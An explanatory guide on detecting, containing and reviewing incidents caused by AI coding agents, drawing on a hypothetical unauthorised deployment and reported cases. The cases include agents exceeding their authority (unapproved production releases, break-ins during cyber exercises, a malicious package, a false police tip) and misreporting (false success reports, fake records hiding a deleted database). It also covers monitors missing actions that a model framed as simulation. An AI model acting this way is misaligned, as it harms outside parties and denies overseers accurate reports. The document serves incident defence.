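# Incident reporting and post-incident review for AI coding agents

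## What counts as an incident or near miss with a coding agent

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit code, run commands and act on software systems with little or no step-by-step approval. Companies use these agents to fix bugs, change infrastructure and release software, and the agents sometimes make mistakes or do more than they were asked to. Incident reporting is how an organisation learns of such an event and records it. Post-incident review then examines, in a structured way, what happened, why, and what should change. Software engineers used both practices before coding agents existed, and they usually call the review a postmortem.

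### An illustrative deployment

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to prepare a change to the code that calculates renewal prices for an online subscription. She expects a draft that a colleague will check. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and installs the new version in staging, the company's test copy of the system. It then deploys the same version to production, the live system that customers use. The change is sound and nothing breaks. The next day another engineer, reading the deployment log to find out why an unrelated job ran slowly, asks her about a production release that is logged under her name but that she did not make.

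Each action the agent took through software, from editing a file to running the deployment command, was a tool call. The session's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. A reviewer will need the trajectory to work out why the agent continued past staging.

It helps to ask separately whether the action in a case like this was authorised, whether it did harm, and whether anyone would have known about it.

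The engineer asked only for a prepared change, so nobody authorised the deployment, even though the company's systems accepted the command. An agent can have technical permission to do many things that no person has approved. Nobody had found any harm by the next day, but an error that affected only annual renewals might take weeks to surface. The company learned of the release only by luck, since no alert or routine check would have caught it. This lack of a reliable way to notice an event is called a detection gap.

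Any combination of answers is possible. If an engineer tells an agent to run a database migration, it may destroy customer records while doing exactly what she asked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote command-line access to a user's machine made system changes that nobody intended and left the computer unusable. The renewal-price deployment is harder to classify because it was unauthorised, harmless and nearly invisible, and the published definitions disagree about how to treat such a case.

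### How two definitions class the example

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, separates events by whether harm occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

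- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category. They also count an organisation's financial and reputational losses as harm to property, so an outage that costs a company sales can be an AI incident even if nobody is hurt.

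Under this scheme, the illustrative deployment is a hazard because unreviewed pricing code in production could plausibly have overcharged customers but did not. However, a hazard can also be a circumstance, and Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's operating context. The agent's standing ability to deploy to production was therefore already a hazard the week before. A company could reasonably worry about that ability, but using it as a trigger for reviews would be unworkable, since every session with production access would qualify.

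The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, counts both harm and near harm as incidents if an AI system played an important part in the chain of events (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). In a near harm, the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

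Nobody stopped the renewal-price deployment. It did no damage because the code happened to be right, and the engineer read the log only afterwards. An editor at the database would therefore probably file it as an "issue", the category for hazards and potential harms without a qualifying event, or leave it out. There is a little room for argument because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for unauthorised action when they assess AI agents, but their test for inclusion still requires an adverse consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience, or a credible near harm.

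The event would also have to become public, because the database records publicly documented allegations and the OECD's own tracker finds its cases in news coverage (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). Neither will include a release that two colleagues sort out over chat.

No agreed standard separates incidents from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the line between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. Legal definitions are narrower and exist to establish who must notify whom.

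For a company's own reviews, it makes sense to separate events that caused harm from those that did not, as the OECD does. It also makes sense to count only events in which the agent did or tried something, so that a risky configuration alone does not qualify. An incident is then an event in which an agent's action contributed to harm, such as an outage, data loss or unauthorised access. A near miss is an event in which an agent took or attempted an action that could have caused serious harm but did not. The table applies all three schemes to the example and to some variations on it.

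| What follows the agent's attempt to deploy | OECD | AI Incident Database | Company's own review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is sound; an engineer sees it in a log the next day | Hazard | Issue, or out of scope | Near miss, with a detection gap |
| The new code overcharges customers | Incident | Incident, if public | Incident |
| The new code is faulty; an engineer happens to notice and reverses it before any renewals run | Hazard | Incident (near harm), if public | Near miss |
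| A permission check built into the agent's software refuses the command | Hazard, arguably | Usually not near harm | Near miss, if the deployment could have done serious harm |

The database's threshold suits a public archive, whose editors have to keep out thousands of ordinary software defects, but it is a poor fit for a company's internal records. A company that used it would record nothing in the top row, where it can learn about its controls without first suffering harm.

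Neither definition depends on whether anyone could have noticed the problem. The database's "issue" does include harm that has not yet been detected, but it does not specify whether a check existed that would have found it. Software engineers, however, have long treated poor detection as reason enough for a review.

### The postmortem before agents

The best-known account of the practice comes from Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its large services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the first edition of the company's book on the subject, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google's teams commonly write one after any of these:

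- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- data loss of any kind
- an intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release
- a resolution time above a set threshold
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the incident by hand

The last trigger fits the case of the engineer with the log fairly well. But a team that read the list literally might still skip the review, because all five triggers are written for problems with the service. Even then, Google lets anyone with a stake in an event ask for a postmortem. It also advises teams to set their criteria before they need them.

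Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the form, using an outage of a Shakespeare search service that lasted 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries but had no effect on revenue. It quantifies the impact so that readers can judge how much the event mattered. The software leaked a resource whenever someone searched for a word that appeared nowhere in Shakespeare, which normally happened too rarely for anyone to notice. Then a sonnet containing such a word was discovered, huge numbers of people searched for the word, and the service collapsed. The leak and the surge in searches were both contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the event would have been less likely or less harmful. In the renewal-price case, the equivalent of the leak is the production access that the agent had all along.

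Google's companion workbook has its own chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, which uses a real outage to compare a bad postmortem with a good one. Google was retiring a rack of servers, and its automation erased the disks as intended but failed at a later step. When engineers ran the process again, the list of machines to retire came back empty because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type around the world. Spare capacity elsewhere absorbed the traffic, so users saw only slightly slower responses during the two days it took to reinstall the machines.

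The bad postmortem for this event blames named colleagues and proposes to make humans less error-prone, while the good one describes what failed in the design. Each corrective action in the good one has an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines goes out of service. The template also has a section headed "Where we got lucky", so ordinary reviews already had a place to record luck. Three years later a similar failure disabled some machines of the same kind, and Google credits the earlier actions with greatly reducing its extent. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it is the right sort of evidence because the same hazard recurred after the fixes and did less damage.

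Reviewers also need a timeline. The Google white paper *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how the record of what human responders did is scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Piecing it together by hand is slow, and the result is often incomplete.

All this depends on blameless review, which looks for the conditions that made an error possible and does not punish the person who made it. Google's reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The company traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. Its argument is mostly practical, that people who expect punishment keep quiet and the organisation then does not hear about its problems. Google is confident that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but it offers no comparison that would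 let an outsider check. People are still responsible for fixing problems under a blameless process, since every corrective action has an owner.

The practice itself is changing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component failed. The renewal-price deployment is somewhat similar, because the tests, the deployment tool and the new code all worked.

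### What agents change

Speed is probably the least novel difference, since the disk erasure took minutes and involved no AI. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do warn that an AI agent's failure can spread much further and faster than a human operator's. Unlike the erasing script, which could only do what its programmers had written, an agent with a command line can combine steps that nobody listed in advance.

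The number of sessions matters more for finding events. The white paper describes organisations aiming for up to four times their previous output, and expects line-by-line review to break down at that volume because tired reviewers will approve changes they have not really read. This is a judgement by engineers who are building for that future, and the paper gives no incident rates to support it. It also points out that a bad change is harder to reverse once dozens of others have followed, because rolling back to the last good version can remove bug fixes and security patches along with the fault. A deployment that goes unnoticed for a day may already be that hard to reverse.

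The log in the example showed the engineer's name because the agent was running with her borrowed credentials. Her colleague could not tell from the entry that an agent had made the release, and if he had been in a hurry he would have assumed that she had. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that agents must not use their developers' standing credentials, and that each agent should have its own identity, with a complete and unalterable record of its actions.

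Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Malesevic and Heiser describe today's AI-based autonomous systems as "not always deterministic" in *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post of May 2026. The faulty decommissioning software would have caused the same disaster every time it received an empty list, which made the bug easy to confirm. But an agent given the same instruction again may stop at staging, so a reviewer can learn very little from one clean run about how often the agent goes further.

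A reviewer can ask an agent, unlike a script, why it acted. Malesevic and Heiser want agents to explain what they did and which options they rejected. The explanation will usually be fluent, but it may be wrong. Even the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its next action, may not reflect what caused the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

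Blameless review is somewhat harder to apply when an agent is involved. It presumes good faith so that people will talk, but that gives a reviewer no reason to assume an agent's account is sincere or complete. The account is another record to check against the tool calls. The people involved still need protection from blame as much as before, including the engineer whose name was on the release and the colleague who read the log and chose to speak up.

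## How incidents come to light and why some are missed

The company in the renewal-price example learned of its unapproved release because an engineer was reading the deployment log for another reason. Companies also learn what their agents have done from automated alerts, the person supervising the session, complaints from outsiders and later searches of old records. Each route reveals some kinds of event easily and others hardly at all, so the events a company knows about are a skewed sample of all events.

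### Automated alerts

Most alerts watch the health of a service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft alert that fires when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past hour. An alert like this quickly catches an agent that breaks something. It would not have fired for the renewal-price deployment, because nothing failed.

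The same study measured how often people notice a problem before the monitors do. The researchers gathered hundreds of thousands of records from Microsoft's internal system, dated June 2020 to February 2024, about incidents in generative AI cloud services, such as the one through which Microsoft's customers use GPT models. They included incidents that engineers had already dealt with and that either named such a service in the record or had a word like "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. They compared these with an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers or customers had reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others.

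Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. They were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Reports that a model had returned nonsense often came from users, because the monitors registered the requests as successful.

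More sensitive monitors would raise more false alarms, which take engineers' time away from real incidents. False alarms already made up 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised, against 3.8% for other services. But human reports are slower to act on. Staff had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the incidents that monitors raised, whose tickets usually name the failing service.

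The 38.3% is a share of recorded incidents. Events that nobody noticed never became tickets, so monitors probably caught less than 61.7% of everything that went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of gaps in automated coverage, and it is good evidence for one company's cloud services. It doesn't give a rate for coding agents, because the records end in early 2024 and mostly describe services that failed, whereas an agent can do something unapproved while every service keeps working.

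Some newer monitors check the agent's actions instead of the service's health. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tests several of them on real cases. Earlier that year, three of the company's Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Researchers ran the records of these exercises through two monitors that had not covered them. One was auto mode, which checks each action proposed in the coding product Claude Code and can block it before it runs. The other was an offline monitor, which scans the record afterwards and flags actions for review.

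| Incident | Actions auto mode would have refused | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| An internal research model broke into an unrelated company | 7% | Enough to raise the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

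The offline monitor did badly on the first case because the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning trace, and the monitor classed the actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the share the monitor flagged rose to about 50%. But in the third case, only the reasoning revealed the event. A company that uses such a monitor should probably run it twice, once with the reasoning trace and once without.

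Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which stop a session when a model tries to leave its test environment, reliably catch all this behaviour. The company built them recently and already knew about these incidents, so replaying the same incidents is a fairly weak test of how the monitors would handle something new. Auto mode was absent from the exercises because it flags too much of the legitimate work. Coding has a milder version of that problem. An alert on every production deployment would have caught the renewal-price release, but it would also have flagged hundreds of approved ones.

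### The engineer supervising the session

An engineer supervising an agent can catch actions that a monitor may miss, because she knows what she asked for and the monitor usually has to infer it. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for Amazon cloud services he had not requested. People open cloud accounts every day, so a general alert would probably not have flagged this one. Only Posta could tell that nobody had asked for it, but even he was unsure what else the agent had touched. This is the usual limit of relying on supervisors, who can recognise an unrequested action they see without knowing how many others there were.

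She may also not be watching. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, too long for anyone to watch in full. Supervisors of long sessions tend to read the agent's closing summary instead. In the renewal-price case, a summary could have accurately reported a finished change and passing tests without mentioning the release.

Auto mode gets the supervisor's attention again by showing her a dialog after three refusals in a row. This helps when the agent keeps getting blocked, but an agent with valid production access may never be blocked.

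### A colleague reading the logs

Someone who reads logs can notice things that no rule covers. *The Agent That Went Rogue* describes an unapproved deployment by Specter that is quite similar to the renewal-price case, but the account is self-published and unverified, and it ends by advertising a product. The narrator, "Jarvis", is also the orchestrator that passes a person's instructions to the other agents, so it is unclear whether a human is telling the story.

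In this account, an agent named Flow was supposed to propose code for review and never deploy it. On 7 March 2026 it switched a production server to a branch of unreviewed changes, ran a full build there and mistakenly committed a backup directory of 3,571 files. The narrator noticed that the active branch was no longer the one set that morning, then checked the version history and the command log. The branch switch is listed at 18:06 in the text but at 18:22 in the log it quotes. A reviewer would have to resolve the discrepancy before relying on either time.

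Even if the story is true, luck played little part in this discovery, because it was Flow's fourth violation and the narrator was watching for another. Specter does not explain how the first three came to light, which would be more useful to know. The account does suggest why they were hard to notice. The builds ran outside working hours, each violation looked slightly different from the last, and production stayed up.

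Independently confirmed cases of unapproved agent deployments discovered by accident are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Companies have no obvious reason to disclose a deployment that did no harm, and most reports of one would not qualify for the public incident databases.

What readers notice in logs also depends on what they expect to see. The renewal-price release had an engineer's name on it, so someone investigating a different question would have scrolled past it.

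### Complaints from outside

Outsiders notice effects that a company has no way to measure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms, especially those spread across many people, come to light only if the people affected report them. An example would be a small overcharge to each of many subscribers.

However, a tip can arrive long after the event. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that reached Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call the company's models, and had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. Although people rather than an agent were responsible, the case is relevant because a faster response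 would have barely reduced the total exposure.

A lack of outside reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. The Claude models were initially found to have broken into three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. In one of those incidents, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The registry's security system removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic still learned of the package only through its own later review.

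On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website during an automated exercise in which it made up tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept investigators from wasting time on a false lead, but it also removed the best chance that a detective would ask where the tip had come from.

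### Searching old records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then began reviewing its own cybersecurity exercises for similar incidents on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after staff saw signs that models might have reached the internet. Staff identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the partner in whose test environment they had occurred, and began contacting the affected organisations. It published the report on 30 July.

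The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, made up the three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for at least three months. Anthropic says it might have found the problem sooner by checking every internet path before the exercises began, by monitoring the logs live, or by reading the transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

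The figure of 141,006 depended on a judgement about which runs to include. The company had relied on an AI agent's search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and was to investigate the incidents, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. When they scanned this set, they found a fourth incident, from January, which predated the other three.

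SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a conflicting network address, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the setup prevented that. It then reached the internet, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one individual's personal information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

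On 2 September, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, the office of US Representative Casar sent the company a follow-up letter. It asked what time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These are good questions to ask anyone who reports that a search found no further incidents.

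The January transcript was missed because it was not among the records searched, so more careful reading would not have helped. A search can only find incidents in the records it covers, so the list of records needs to be checked against a separate source. For instance, a company could compare the sessions it has searched with the sessions its model provider billed it for.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

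The scan's recovery of the known incidents is reassuring, but they were an easy test because all four came from exercises by one partner, and the company knew about them before the scan began. Other incidents might leave no public address in the transcript. For example, if an agent deployed unreviewed code inside its own company's network, its transcript could easily be among the 472 million that the first stage set aside.

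Reading a random sample of those records wouldn't rule out a large number of missed incidents either. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 held an incident, but that could still mean up to about 470,000 records with incidents. The team can learn more by writing test records of invented incidents of several kinds, mixing them in with the real ones, and counting how many get through each stage.

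The result also depends on how severe an event must be to count. The September statement was about severe cases, so it did not mean that nothing else had happened. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered much less severe. In some, a model had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in others it had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

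The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that few developers could search this many transcripts, but most companies won't need to. A team with a few thousand recorded agent sessions might finish a text search for deployment commands in an afternoon.

### What to do with a lucky find

Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses as part of their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. For now, companies will learn of many near misses by luck. When that happens, a reviewer should explain why discovery depended on luck, separately from what the agent did.

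A good way to start is to suppose that nobody had looked and trace what would have happened. In the renewal-price example, no alert would have revealed the release if the second engineer hadn't opened the deployment log. The colleague due to review the draft might have noticed that the code was already live, or he might have approved it without noticing. Customers would have had no reason to complain, because the prices were correct. The release would probably never have come to light, and that detection gap belongs in the review even though this release did no damage.

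Time to detection runs from the agent's action to the moment a person first understood what the agent had done. It should be kept separate from the time the company then took to respond or to tell anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Philadelphia's police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the false tip. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Most of the delay was therefore in detection, and faster notification would have saved at most nine days.

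In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access came to light in August.

| Event in 2026 | Agent acted | Discovery | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or soon after | At least six months |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found first | April | 24 July | About three to four months |
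| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Six to eleven weeks |

Averages of these times are misleading on their own because they leave out events that nobody has found yet, whose times are still growing. When a company starts to search its old records, its average may well go up because it finds events that would otherwise never have been counted. Managers who set a target for the average should know in advance that such a rise is a sign of progress.

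The reviewer also has to look for earlier cases, because the first event found is often not the first that happened, as the January incident showed. In the renewal-price example, the search should go back to the day the agent first had access to production and cover every session in which an engineer asked only for a draft. Borrowed credentials make this harder, but the reviewer can separate the agent's releases from the engineer's own by comparing release times with the times of tool calls in the recorded sessions.

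### Matching deployments to approvals

A routine comparison would have found the renewal-price release without any luck. Every day, a script takes each production deployment and looks for the approval that covers it. The deployment record has to contain the exact version released, the time, the environment and the identity that ran the command. The approval record has to contain the version and environment that somebody approved, who approved them and when. The script then lists any deployment for which:

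- there is no approval
- the approval covers a different version, or covers only staging
- the approval came after the deployment
- the identity that deployed the code also approved it, or another agent did
- the log gives a person's name, but the command appears among an agent's tool calls

The renewal-price release would have appeared on the next day's list because it had no approval, and again because the engineer's name was on an agent's command. The comparison doesn't depend on anything going wrong, so the release would have appeared whether or not the code was faulty. Approved releases stay off the list, so it should be short enough for somebody to read.

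Emergency fixes will show up too if engineers release them first and get approval later. Someone has to check those and record the reason. If they make up most of the list, people will stop reading it.

The comparison misses any change that bypasses the deployment system. In Specter's account, Flow switched branches and ran the build directly on the server, and a deployment log might have had no entry for that. A second script can catch such changes by checking the version each server is running against the last approved release. The narrator made the same check by eye.

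False approvals are a harder problem. Specter reports that after the incident, the operators decided to accept approvals only directly from a person, not through another agent. A script can enforce that rule if approvals carry a verified identity, but it can't check whether the person read the change. It also won't find unapproved acts other than deployments, such as the cloud sign-up on Posta's machine. To find those, a company has to compare other records, for example by checking new accounts and charges against purchase approvals.

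### Estimating what nobody found

A company that finds events in two independent ways can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Suppose that over a year its monitors find 12 unapproved agent actions and its staff, working separately, find 10. Four are on both lists, so the company knows of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18.

The method comes from wildlife counts, where biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here, the staff's 10 events serve as a test of the monitors. The monitors had found 4 of those 10, which suggests that they find about 40% of all events. If their 12 events are 40% of the total, the total is 30:

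N ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

This simple formula tends to run high when the numbers are small. A standard correction, known as Chapman's estimator, gives a slightly lower figure:

N ≈ (13 × 11) / 5 − 1 = 27.6

The company can therefore estimate that about 28 to 30 events occurred, of which 10 to 12 remain unknown. The uncertainty is wide, since the simple formula would give 40 events if the lists had shared three and 24 if they had shared five. A single mistaken match would change the estimate by that much, so the staff must also remove false alarms and agree on which entries describe the same event.

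A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because monitors and people are both more likely to notice events that cause visible faults. The resulting overlap makes the monitors seem to catch a larger share of events than they do, so the estimate is too low.

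Suppose there were actually 70 events, 10 conspicuous and 60 quiet. The monitors find 6 conspicuous events and 6 quiet ones, and the staff find 6 conspicuous events and 4 quiet ones. If chance alone decides the overlap within each group, the expected number of events found by both is 3.6 among the conspicuous ones (6 × 6 / 10) and 0.4 among the quiet ones (6 × 4 / 60). The totals are still 12 for the monitors, 10 for the staff and 4 for both, so the company would still estimate about 30 events, which is 40 too few.

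Ordinary working habits add to the effect. If an alert goes to a shared channel and an engineer investigates and files a report, the event appears on both lists even though only the monitor found it. Recording who first learned of the event, and how, prevents some of this.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If staff read logs only for systems that have no monitors, for example, the lists will overlap little. But in most companies the same obvious events draw everyone's attention, so it is safer to treat 28 to 30 as a likely minimum. The estimate does not cover events that neither list could contain, such as changes that leave no record.

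The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's two searches. The first search and its August addition found four incidents, and the wider scan found the same four. With those counts, the formula gives a total of four, which would mean the searches missed none. But both searches used AI to look for internet access in transcripts, so each was likely to miss the same incidents as the other.

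## Stopping the agent and preserving the records

Once someone notices an unapproved action, the company has to prevent further harm without destroying the evidence. These aims can conflict, because some evidence may exist only in a running session.

### The first hour

The responder may be a single engineer on call, so the company should settle the order of the steps beforehand. This order suits most cases:

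1. Stop the session and any sessions it started. Interrupt the agent if the software allows it, but leave the session open, since closing it may erase material that exists only in memory. Write down the time.
2. Revoke the credentials the agent used, at the service that accepts them. Deleting a key from the laptop is not enough, because another session or a script may have a copy.
3. Check for work that will go ahead without the session, such as scheduled jobs, queued deployments and tasks the agent gave to other agents. Pause this work instead of deleting it.
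4. Protect the backups. Remove the agent's access to them and suspend any routine job that overwrites old copies.
5. Copy the records to a place where neither the agent nor the account it used can change them.
6. Repair the damage.

Some playbooks reverse the first two steps. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a draft from June 2026, advises responders to "cut the hands, not the brain", which means revoking the agent's access first. Akto, a security vendor, also revokes credentials before ending sessions. Revocation stops every session that depends on a credential, including any the responder doesn't know about. But an agent that is deleting files on a laptop needs no credentials to continue, so the responder has to stop that session first.

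Revoking an agent's access is awkward when the agent uses a person's credentials. In the renewal-price case, the company would have had to lock out the engineer just when it needed her help. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, avoids this problem. Each session gets its own limited token, and revoking it leaves the user's access intact.

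The third step is easy to forget. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly carry over material from earlier sessions in memory files, project instructions and the saved state of scheduled agents. An attacker who plants instructions in one of these files (prompt injection) can influence the agent every time it starts. Ending the session doesn't remove the instructions, so the responder should copy the files and then clean them.

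Containment can also be fairly mild. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests limiting an agent to read-only tools or requiring approval for high-impact actions, and it prefers reversible measures. Such limits would probably have been enough for the renewal-price release, since the code was sound. If the session had already ended, the responder could have gone almost straight to copying the records.

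### Why repair comes last

Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* warns that restarting an agent, updating its model or clearing its context destroys evidence. But if the renewal-price code had been overcharging customers, the company could hardly have left it running for the sake of an investigation. Roval AI would accept a shutdown that destroys evidence only when letting the agent continue would do more harm than losing it.

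Copying the transcript and noting which version is in production takes minutes, and an engineer can then usually roll back with little loss of evidence. Repairs that overwrite the damaged system are more worrying. If someone restores a backup over a damaged database, for instance, nobody can examine what the agent changed. Restoring into a new database and keeping the damaged one is safer.

An agent asked to undo its own mistake may still be acting on the false assumption that caused it, though people are often tempted to ask because the agent is fast and already has the context. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a user of Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. The agent listed the original folder,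 found it empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed.

In a second case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data. The Stack reports that the agent had also generated fake user records to hide its mistake. Fake records make it harder to establish what a database contained.

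Two cases don't show how often agents fail at repairs, and newer models may do better. But even a competent repair changes files and database entries before anyone has recorded their condition, and it adds tool calls for the reviewers to sort through. The agent should therefore do nothing further until somebody has saved the state. After that, a fresh session with new credentials and a person supervising can help with the repair.

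### What to save

Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator needs and match each item to the kinds of causes it can help test, from system design to the agent's own errors. This checklist condenses their list for a coding agent.

| Save | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts | What did the person ask for, and what limits did they set? |
| The system prompt and project instructions | What standing instructions did the agent have? |
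| Outside content, such as web pages, tickets and files | Did something the agent read change its course? |
| The reasoning trace | What did the model write about its options before it acted? |
| Tool calls, results and errors, with times | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Logs from the software around the model | Did a filter or other component block, drop or alter anything? |
| Exact model and software versions, with recent changes | Did an update introduce the problem? |
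| Settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is | What would someone need to re-run the session? |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | Did a person grant this access, or did the agent find or create it? |
| The state of the affected systems before, during and after | What changed? |

The earlier state is probably the hardest to get, because nobody knew they would need it. Reviewers can often recover it from the deployment history, version control and the last backup. In the renewal-price case, the reviewer would want to know which version production was running before the release and what permissions the engineer's credentials had that day.

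Responders should save any outside content the agent read, as well as its address, because a web page may change or disappear. This content is easy to overlook because the record of tool calls looks complete. Anthropic points out that after a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

A complete transcript can still mislead, because it might contain an instruction that the model no longer had when it acted. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation of four coding tools, notes that Claude Code can lose a limit the user has stated if it shortens a long conversation and drops that message. The record should therefore show when any shortening took place.

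### Telling the agent's actions from the developer's

Coding tools attribute their work differently. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits (saved code changes), with the person who assigned the task as co-author, and each commit message links to the session's logs. Claude Code posts replies to code-review comments under the developer's own GitHub account, and only a label in the text distinguishes them from the developer's. By default it also names the model as a co-author of its commits, but Farrag and Saber found that users can switch this off, so a commit that doesn't name a model may still be an agent's work.

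GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an AI agent, but the documented field that identifies the agent's session appears only in entries for creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code. An investigator might therefore learn from the log that an agent merged a change, but not which session did it. The documentation for three of the four tools describes no record of a deployment. In a case like the renewal-price release, the company's own deployment log could be the only record outside the transcript.

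Farrag and Saber read documentation but did not test the products, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. A company can check its own setup by having an agent make a harmless change and seeing whose name appears in each log.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend giving an agent its own identity. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have one or act as an extension of its user. A separate identity is better for an investigation.

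### Where the records are and how long they last

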